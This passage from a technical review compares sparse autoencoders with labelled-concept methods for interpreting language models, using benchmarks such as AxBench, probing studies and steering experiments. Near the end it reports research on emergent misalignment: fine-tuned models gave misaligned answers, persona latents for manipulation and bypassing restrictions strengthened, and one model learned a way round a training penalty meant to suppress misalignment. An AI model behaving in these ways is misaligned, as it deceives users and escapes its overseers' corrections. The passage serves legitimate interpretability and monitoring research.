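On artificial mixtures of circles, spheres, spirals and other shapes, capture worked best with about four active latents per input. Fewer led to shattering and more to dilution. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama's activations and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed it. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions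 the manifold occupies, so they conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

Dilution doesn't always make the individual latents meaningless. Most SAEs represented calendar years with some latents that responded to the last digit (every tenth year) and others that responded to the decade. This matches how people write years, and may be a more useful description than a position on a curve. Colour has no such natural division. If twelve latents each cover a twelfth of the colour wheel, shifting all of them by half a step may fit just as well. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this freedom explains some of the differences between training runs. They add that steering with one latent can fail because it pushes the activation off the manifold.

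### Looking for groups of latents

If a manifold is spread over many latents, a researcher has to find out which ones belong together. Similar dictionary vectors are a poor guide, because latents for opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues use the pattern of activity instead. They write $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active and $s_i = -1$ if it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

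$$p(s) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\right)$$

$h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how latents $i$ and $j$ affect each other's chances of being active, after controlling for all the other latents. Capture produces mostly positive couplings, because the latents are active together. Seven latents that each represent a day of the week would have strongly negative couplings, because an activation that represents Monday rarely represents Tuesday too. The method therefore groups latents with strong couplings of either sign.

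In a test with three latents for each of three known manifolds, the couplings clearly separated the groups. So did a simpler measure of how often one latent is active when another is, but similarity between dictionary vectors did not. Applied to a whole SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which represents how much error or imprecision a scientific text attributes to a measurement. This concept is abstract in that it belongs to no particular object or topic. But Bhalla and colleagues call the approach a workaround, because a latent that takes part in several concepts blurs the groups.

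Peng and colleagues argue that curves don't refute their theory of atoms. Smoothly overlapping patterns of activity are enough to make the activations trace a curve, even if every atom has an unrelated direction. They found small sets of latents that reproduce the curves for dates and colours. Both accounts may therefore fit the same activations, but they differ on whether the separate latents or the whole curve is the better unit for explaining what the model does.

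Another option is to treat a whole subspace as one concept from the start. Johanna Vielhaben, Stefan Blücher and Nils Strodthoff proposed this for image classifiers in 2023 as multi-dimensional concept discovery. They cluster activations so that each group lies close to a low-dimensional subspace, and give the concept as many directions as it needs. An activation then splits into one part for each concept and a remainder:

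$$z = z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_m + z_{\text{rest}}$$

When the logits are weighted sums of $z$, each class's logit is the sum of the contributions from each part, plus a fixed offset for that class. A circle of days would need only one two-dimensional concept. This approach also avoids part of the identifiability problem, since any two independent directions in a plane define the same plane. However, the method doesn't identify which directions within the subspace are meaningful, and someone still has to choose how many dimensions each concept gets.

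### The network's own neurons

Neurons need no fitting, and the network's own structure defines them. In each layer of a language model, a block of neurons applies a non-linearity to each number separately. For example, in a two-neuron block, ReLU turns the pre-activation (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that result by 90 degrees gives (0, 1). Rotating first instead gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the results differ, one can't rotate the numbers before the non-linearity and simply undo the rotation afterwards, which removes the freedom to choose almost any $R$.

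This gives neurons a good claim to belong to the model, but it doesn't make them convenient for explaining behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how many units one needs to account for a model's choice of verb. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "does" to "do". The score $m$ is the difference between the two logits. For a chosen set of units $C$, called a circuit, they set all the other units to their average values and computed

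$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the score when every unit has its average value. If the full model scores 4, the averages alone score 0 and the circuit scores 3.6, faithfulness is 0.9. They also averaged out the circuit and kept everything else, which should bring the same ratio close to 0 if the circuit contains everything important.

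Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than SAE latents. Arora and colleagues attribute part of this gap to those studies measuring the block's output, where a further matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons directly, just after the non-linearity, made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The rest of the gap came from how researchers estimate each unit's importance. A more accurate method replaces non-linear steps with linear approximations when computing slopes. With this method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results, and neurons needed no larger circuits than SAE latents did.

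The comparison favored the SAEs in one respect, because a circuit could include an SAE's whole reconstruction error as a single unit, while neurons leave no such error. However, the main test used only four simple sentence patterns and one family of SAEs, each with eight times as many latents as the layer's activation has dimensions. Additional tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

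A small circuit is helpful only if someone can understand its parts. Arora and colleagues therefore asked Llama's chat version for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful automatically generated descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer as expected for every group except the one for the general idea of a state. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

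Choosing 23 neurons out of 257 leaves room for wishful selection, and the descriptions come from another language model. The steering results are stronger evidence because steering tests what the neurons do. They also fit Cammarata's claim that neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed. But Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they want better ways to group them.

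Their result covers only the neurons inside these blocks. Many SAEs are trained on the running activation that passes from layer to layer. This activation has no separate non-linearity for each coordinate, so there is no comparable reason to treat its coordinates as the right units.

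## When is discovery better than starting from labelled concepts?

Discovery is better when nobody knows which concept matters, because labelled methods need a known concept to start from. If a researcher already knows which concept to look for, they can collect examples and compute a concept vector from them. Direct comparisons on such concepts have mostly favoured labels. Using labels also avoids most of the work of naming and checking discovered concepts, many of which change from one training run to the next.

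### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each. For each of 500 concepts, GPT-4o-mini wrote passages that contained the concept, and the team combined these with ordinary passages to make 144 training examples. The test set also included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For example, a hard negative for financial banks might mention a river bank.

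The first task was to detect the concept in new passages. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The second task was to steer the model towards the concept while it followed an unrelated instruction. A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any 0 makes the overall score 0.

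| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes the model through small added matrices | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which trains one vector to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
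| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The SAE's low detection score is mostly due to inaccurate descriptions of its latents. Wu and colleagues took their 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions of SAE latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. When they used the training examples to choose a latent instead, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary therefore often contained a suitable latent with a different description. But finding that latent required labelled examples, and a difference of means did better with the same labels.

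Counting words was almost as good, so most of these concepts can be detected from vocabulary. AxBench acknowledges that the descriptions lean towards individual tokens and miss higher-level abstractions. It is therefore a poor guide to how the methods would compare on a more abstract concept such as deception.

The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE latents. This may be because a probe can use a neuron just to cancel noise. Suppose two neurons have the values $(s+n,\ n)$, where $s$ is the strength of the concept and $n$ is something unrelated. The probe (1, −1) subtracts the second neuron from the first and recovers $s$. But adding (1, −1) to the activation raises $s$ by 2 and lowers $n$ by 1. If $n$ has the same average with and without the concept, the difference of means is a multiple of (1, 0), and adding that changes only $s$.

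### Did AxBench steer with the wrong latents?

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that it did. They distinguish latents that detect something in the input from latents that push the output towards particular words. To find the second kind, they list the 20 tokens that a latent's dictionary vector promotes most under the logit lens. They then amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the model becomes to produce one of those tokens. This gives the latent's output score, which requires no examples of the concept.

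The two roles rarely coincided. One latent in an early layer was active on the word "primary" and had an output score near zero. Strongly amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as though continuing from "primary". Another latent, in a later layer, had an output score of 0.81 for words such as "hair", although none of the tokens that activated it most were in its own list. Moderately amplifying this latent produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

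On AxBench's concepts for Gemma 2 9B, Arad and colleagues raised the steering score to 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at the other by discarding latents with output scores below 0.1. LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580, and prompting about 1.07 at both layers. Only part of the improvement over the SAE scores that Wu and colleagues reported (0.191 and 0.140) comes from the filter, because Arad and colleagues' unfiltered latents already scored 0.293 and 0.387. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose latents steer badly, while the other methods' averages include all 500 concepts.

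Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead attribute the poor results to the latents' automatic descriptions. They replaced these with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and found the tag that this share best predicted. They kept the 50 best matches in each forum and used each latent to steer towards its matched tag. With tags from several forums, the latents scored about as well as LoRA had. Randomly chosen latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions did about as badly as in AxBench.

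Their method matched latents to tags mainly by when the latents were active. Leaving out Arad's output score made only a modest difference, so a well-matched name was usually enough to predict what a latent would do to the text. This is encouraging for interpretation, but it applies to the 50 best matches per forum, not to a typical latent. Prompting also still worked better than steering. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and value it mainly as a test of whether a name is right.

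Splitting is another reason to choose latents carefully. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it. Latents whose vectors resembled a probe for the behaviour steered about equally well, so ranking by correlation can miss useful fragments of a split concept.

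### Do latents make better probes?

Even if single latents are poor detectors, a probe trained on latents might need fewer examples than one trained on raw activations, because each latent is supposed to represent one concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two answers.

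When many methods are compared on a test set, the best one can win by luck. The team therefore picked the best method for each task on validation data and only then measured it on the test set. They did this once with five ordinary methods, ranging from logistic regression to a small neural network, and again with the SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probes were picked in 14 of the 113 tasks, yet adding them slightly lowered average test performance.

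SAE probes did not help on average when there were as few as two training examples or when one answer was much rarer than the other. With wrong labels in the training data, they did no better than logistic regression. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data, such as when the text was in another language. In one such task, the probe had to recognise the phrase "living room", and one of its eight latents supposedly represented materials for scientific experiments. Dropping the least relevant latents improved the probe slightly, so some of the failures came from accidental associations in the training data.

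In a 2025 account of negative results, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar finding on a task closer to safety work. They trained probes to recognise requests with harmful intent, using about 4,000 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (text meant to get round a model's safeguards). They then tested the probes on other datasets, which included different jailbreaks and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

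An ordinary linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE latent did not fit even the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data but did clearly worse on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions lost 0.04–0.05 AUROC on the new prompts, so the SAE had failed to capture some of the information.

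Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and gave them lower priority. They accepted that the task might have been unsuitable. "Harmful intent" may depend on so many considerations that no small set of latents would capture it, even in a perfect dictionary. But a linear probe captured it easily, and whatever the reason SAEs missed it, a method that misses such an important concept is of limited use for monitoring.

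The poor results may also be due to weak SAEs. Most of the designs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recovered fewer than a tenth of the known concepts, so these tests may measure the quality of current SAEs more than the value of the approach. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni's team accepts that a future kind of SAE might be useful even if current ones are not. That is a reason to do more research, but it doesn't help someone who needs a detector now.

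### Labels can find more than a straight boundary

Labelled methods have improved too. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) computes concept vectors with a recursive feature machine, which can use relationships that a linear probe misses. It first fits a flexible, curved predictor $f$ of the concept's strength to labelled activations (by kernel ridge regression). It then asks which directions in activation space change the prediction most, by averaging over the $n$ examples:

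$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(z_i)\,\nabla f(z_i)^{\top}$$

Next it multiplies the activations by $M^{1/2}$, which stretches them along the directions that matter, and fits the predictor again. After several rounds, it takes the top eigenvectors of $M$, the directions along which $f$ varies most, as the concept vectors.

Suppose a concept is present when the first of two neurons is 1 or −1, and absent when it is 0. The average activation is zero in both groups, so the difference of means gives no direction. The predictor $f(z) = z_1^2$ is correct in all three cases, and its slope always points along the first neuron, so the top eigenvector is (1, 0). An eigenvector has no preferred sign. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) chooses the sign from the correlation with the labels, which is zero in this example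 because a step in either direction can add the concept.

A recursive feature machine still needs labelled examples of each concept, so it can produce a better detector for a labelled concept but doesn't discover new ones.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that both kinds of method can fail when familiar concepts occur in a new combination. The earlier example with three concept vectors in two dimensions shows how this happens to a probe. Suppose the probe has to detect the first concept, and its training data contain $d_1+d_2$ and $d_2+d_3$. The obvious boundary lies halfway between these two activations. The new combination $d_1+d_3$ is equally far from both, so it falls on the boundary and the probe can't classify it, even though it contains the first concept at full strength.

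A method with access to the three vectors has no such difficulty, because $d_1+d_3$ is the only combination of two of them with positive strengths that produces this activation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that, with a million concepts of which 100 are active at a time, sparse coding needs about 920 dimensions and linear detection about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000. The formulas behind these figures leave out constant factors, so the figures show how the two requirements scale rather than precise limits.

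SAEs should have an advantage here, but they also failed in experiments with known concepts. The team replaced the SAE's one-step encoder with a separate search for each activation, and the failures remained. When they gave the same search the true dictionary, it recovered the concepts almost perfectly. The learned dictionary vectors pointed in the wrong directions, so the main problem is learning the dictionary. This is compatible with the results of Choi and colleagues, who also used a separate search, but did so while learning the dictionary.

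Classical dictionary learning gave better vectors than SAEs when there were few concepts, but it also failed when there were many. On real activations, a separate search with a learned dictionary beat ordinary probing for Pythia 70M. For the larger Gemma 2 2B, the search beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets, but this is a weaker test because ordinary probes often beat SAEs too. The theoretical objection to linear probes is sound, but it hasn't yet led to a better detector for large models.

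### When the concept is the answer

All these tests start with a concept and measure how well a method detects or produces it. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why SAEs look so weak, and that they are better suited to questions whose answer is a concept, such as what makes people click on a headline. The answer may be a familiar idea, such as surprise, and is unknown only in that the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer beforehand.

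The argument is that an SAE's mistakes do more harm in detection than in a search for explanations. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a detector built on it is at a disadvantage, and every case the latent misses is an error. In a search for explanations, the latent only has to give someone an idea to test. If a latent for surprising headlines does not activate on a third of them, someone can still recognise what the others have in common, label all the headlines for surprise and test the idea without the SAE. Absorption therefore does less damage in a search, provided enough examples remain to suggest the concept.

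Peng and colleagues don't claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts, and they accept that some researchers consider steering and detection more important problems. Their distinction between discovering concepts and acting on known ones fits the results so far, but failure is harder to notice in discovery. Researchers can score a detector on the harmful requests it misses, but they can't tell what is missing from a list of suggestions by reading it. The fair test is whether an SAE suggests better ideas than other search methods do.

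### Suggesting hypotheses from text

HypotheSAEs, a method by Rajiv Movva and others, has passed a test of this kind. It starts with texts that each have an outcome, such as news headlines with the number of clicks they received. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its three steps. An SAE turns each text's embedding into latent values $f_{ij}$. A statistical model then selects the latents that best predict the outcome $y_i$. LASSO, one such model, minimises

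$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j f_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

The penalty sets most of the weights $\beta_j$ to zero, and the latents with nonzero weights are the candidates. Finally, a language model compares texts that strongly activate a candidate with texts that don't activate it, and writes the difference as a hypothesis.

In headlines, the SAE's concepts included protest, economic inequality and questions about how to do something. In speeches to the US Congress, they included criticism of inaction and people named Katie or Kathryn. Peng and colleagues, who include Movva, report that the method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or asking a language model for ideas, and that raters found its hypotheses more helpful. It also did better than selecting from the embedding's dimensions, so the SAE step helped.

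A labelled method could have tested any of these concepts, since none is hard to define or annotate, but it couldn't have picked them out of the thousands of others that might predict clicks. Whether any of them causes clicks is still unknown. Headlines about protest, for example, may simply appear on days with more readers.

A wide search also produces coincidences. If 1,000 irrelevant latents each have a 5% chance of looking significant, about 50 will. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which applies SAEs to economics, therefore uses statistical tests designed for many hypotheses. Its SAE also learned its concepts from separate text, so the data used to test the concepts did not shape them.

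### Unexpected behaviour in models

Researchers can apply the same kind of search to a model's training data or behaviour. Peng and colleagues cite a study that looked for concepts in AI answers that people preferred during training. People chose toxic answers surprisingly often and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. A second study compared two sizes of an open model and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Someone labelling concepts in advance would probably have included toxicity, but would have been much less likely to include archaic spelling.

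Smith and colleagues' one clear success came from a search of this sort. While preparing their test of harmful intent, they examined the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts and found one that seemed to represent question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team corrected the data, which also improved the ordinary probe that later outperformed the SAE.

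Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an SAE, by training an ordinary probe on the labels and then reading the passages in a large general corpus that scored highest on it. If a probe meant to detect harm gives its highest scores to harmless commands, it has learned something other than harm. A probe trained on labels can therefore reveal an unlabelled concept, but only one that is confounded with the label.

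The concepts a model uses while reasoning are harder to find by starting from labels. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found one latent for sums whose last digit is 5 and another for adding numbers near 40 and 50, which together lead to 95. A probe could have confirmed either latent, but few people would have thought to train one for "roughly 40 plus roughly 50". The narrowness of many latents is useful here. When the same model wrote a couplet, a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line ending in that word. A latent for animals in general would not have shown that the model had already planned the rhyme.

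### The persona latents

Emergent misalignment is a more serious example. A language model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow area can behave badly in unrelated ones. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers linked this change to latents that seem to represent kinds of character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes in its review of this work that steering with a single such latent can increase or reduce the bad behaviour. The useful discovery was that training on narrow mistakes had drawn on the model's broader representation of what sort of speaker to be.

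*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeated the search on other models, which gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time after harmful fine-tuning. The researchers examined by hand the latents that shifted most. In every model, latents for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass restrictions became stronger, while those for refusal, empathy and being an assistant became weaker. Because the pattern appeared in every model, it is unlikely to be an accident of one dictionary.

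Most of the latents with large shifts, however, were for things unrelated to alignment, such as conversation layout. The researchers used their own judgement to pick about 30 candidates per model for steering. A search can therefore list the right concepts without distinguishing them from the rest, and someone who expected to find villains could choose the latents that fit.

A labelled method would probably have found part of this. Once the bad behaviour is known, aligned and misaligned answers can serve as labelled examples. Researchers have found that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction in activation space, so it should be possible to compute that direction without an SAE. But the resulting vector would only be labelled "misaligned", with no indication that sarcasm and role-play were involved.

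Either sort of vector can explain a behaviour but be too incomplete to prevent it, because the model can use other representations. When one team penalised the misalignment latents during fine-tuning, the model had learned a way round the penalty by the second pass through the data. A penalty on a trait's direction failed similarly, because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions.

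### Combining labels with discovery

AxBench, the main evidence against SAEs, also shows how the two approaches can work together. Its concepts came from SAE latents, and its labelled examples came afterwards. Vectors computed from those examples detected the concepts and steered the model better than the original latents did. Wu and colleagues then computed such vectors for all of the roughly 16,000 concepts in an SAE's list. They point out that researchers can add a new concept to a labelled dictionary without retraining the others, while an SAE can supply concepts that nobody would have proposed.

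A different combination starts with labels and looks for whatever they leave out. Let the columns of $V$ be the vectors of the labelled concepts and $c$ their strengths in an activation. A hybrid dictionary represents the activation as

$$z \approx Vc + W_{\text{dec}}f + b$$

where $V$ stays fixed and training finds the additional vectors in $W_{\text{dec}}$ and their sparse code $f$. In the earlier example of cats, dogs, cars and trucks, the three directions from the class means explain everything except the fourth neuron. A cat facing left has the activation (2, 1, 0, 3), so the remainder is (0, 0, 0, 3), and for one facing right it is (0, 0, 0, −3). Two additional latents, one for each pose, are enough to complete the description.

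The result depends on clean labelled vectors. In the version where 90% of the trucks face left, the class means also include pose information. Removing the same three differences then removes about 60% of the pose vector's squared length and leaves only the direction (0.19, 0, 0.75, 0.63). This direction gives more weight to the third neuron, which separates cars from trucks, than to pose. A method applied to this remainder would find a mixture of pose and vehicle type, which someone could easily mistake for a new concept.

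*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* accounts for the known factors when selecting latents, without changing the SAE or subtracting anything from the activations. One simple way is to add the known factors to the LASSO without penalizing them, so that a latent is selected only if it improves the prediction beyond what they achieve. With headlines, a researcher might include length and topic. A latent for celebrity news would then be dropped if topic already explained the clicks on those headlines, while one for surprise could remain.

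### A practical order of work

For most projects, it makes sense to start with labels, because they take little effort to collect and produce good detectors. The labelled examples should include unusual pairings, such as trucks that face right, so that the vector for one concept doesn't also encode another. Testing the probes on combinations missing from the training data shows whether the vectors mix concepts. If the labelled concepts are enough to answer the question, there is no reason to train an SAE.

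The next step is to measure what those concepts leave unexplained. Variance alone is a poor measure of this. Pose accounted for 64% of the variance in the four-class example, but it may not affect which class the network predicts. A more informative test is to keep only the labelled part of each activation and measure how much of the network's behaviour remains, as completeness scores do. The inputs on which the behaviour changes most are the best place to look for a missing concept.

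Discovery can then concentrate on those inputs. It is safer to select latents that improve predictions of the behaviour when added to the labelled concepts than to train only on what the labelled vectors leave unexplained, because errors in those vectors then don't distort the latents. Training a second SAE from a different random start will show which candidates recur, and a candidate that appears only once needs stronger evidence.

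Each promising candidate needs a provisional name and a new set of labelled examples, including near misses to check that the name is not too broad. A probe or a difference of means trained on these examples will often detect the concept better than the latent did. Ablation or steering can test whether the network uses the concept. If it does, the researcher can add the concept to the labelled list and measure again what remains unexplained.
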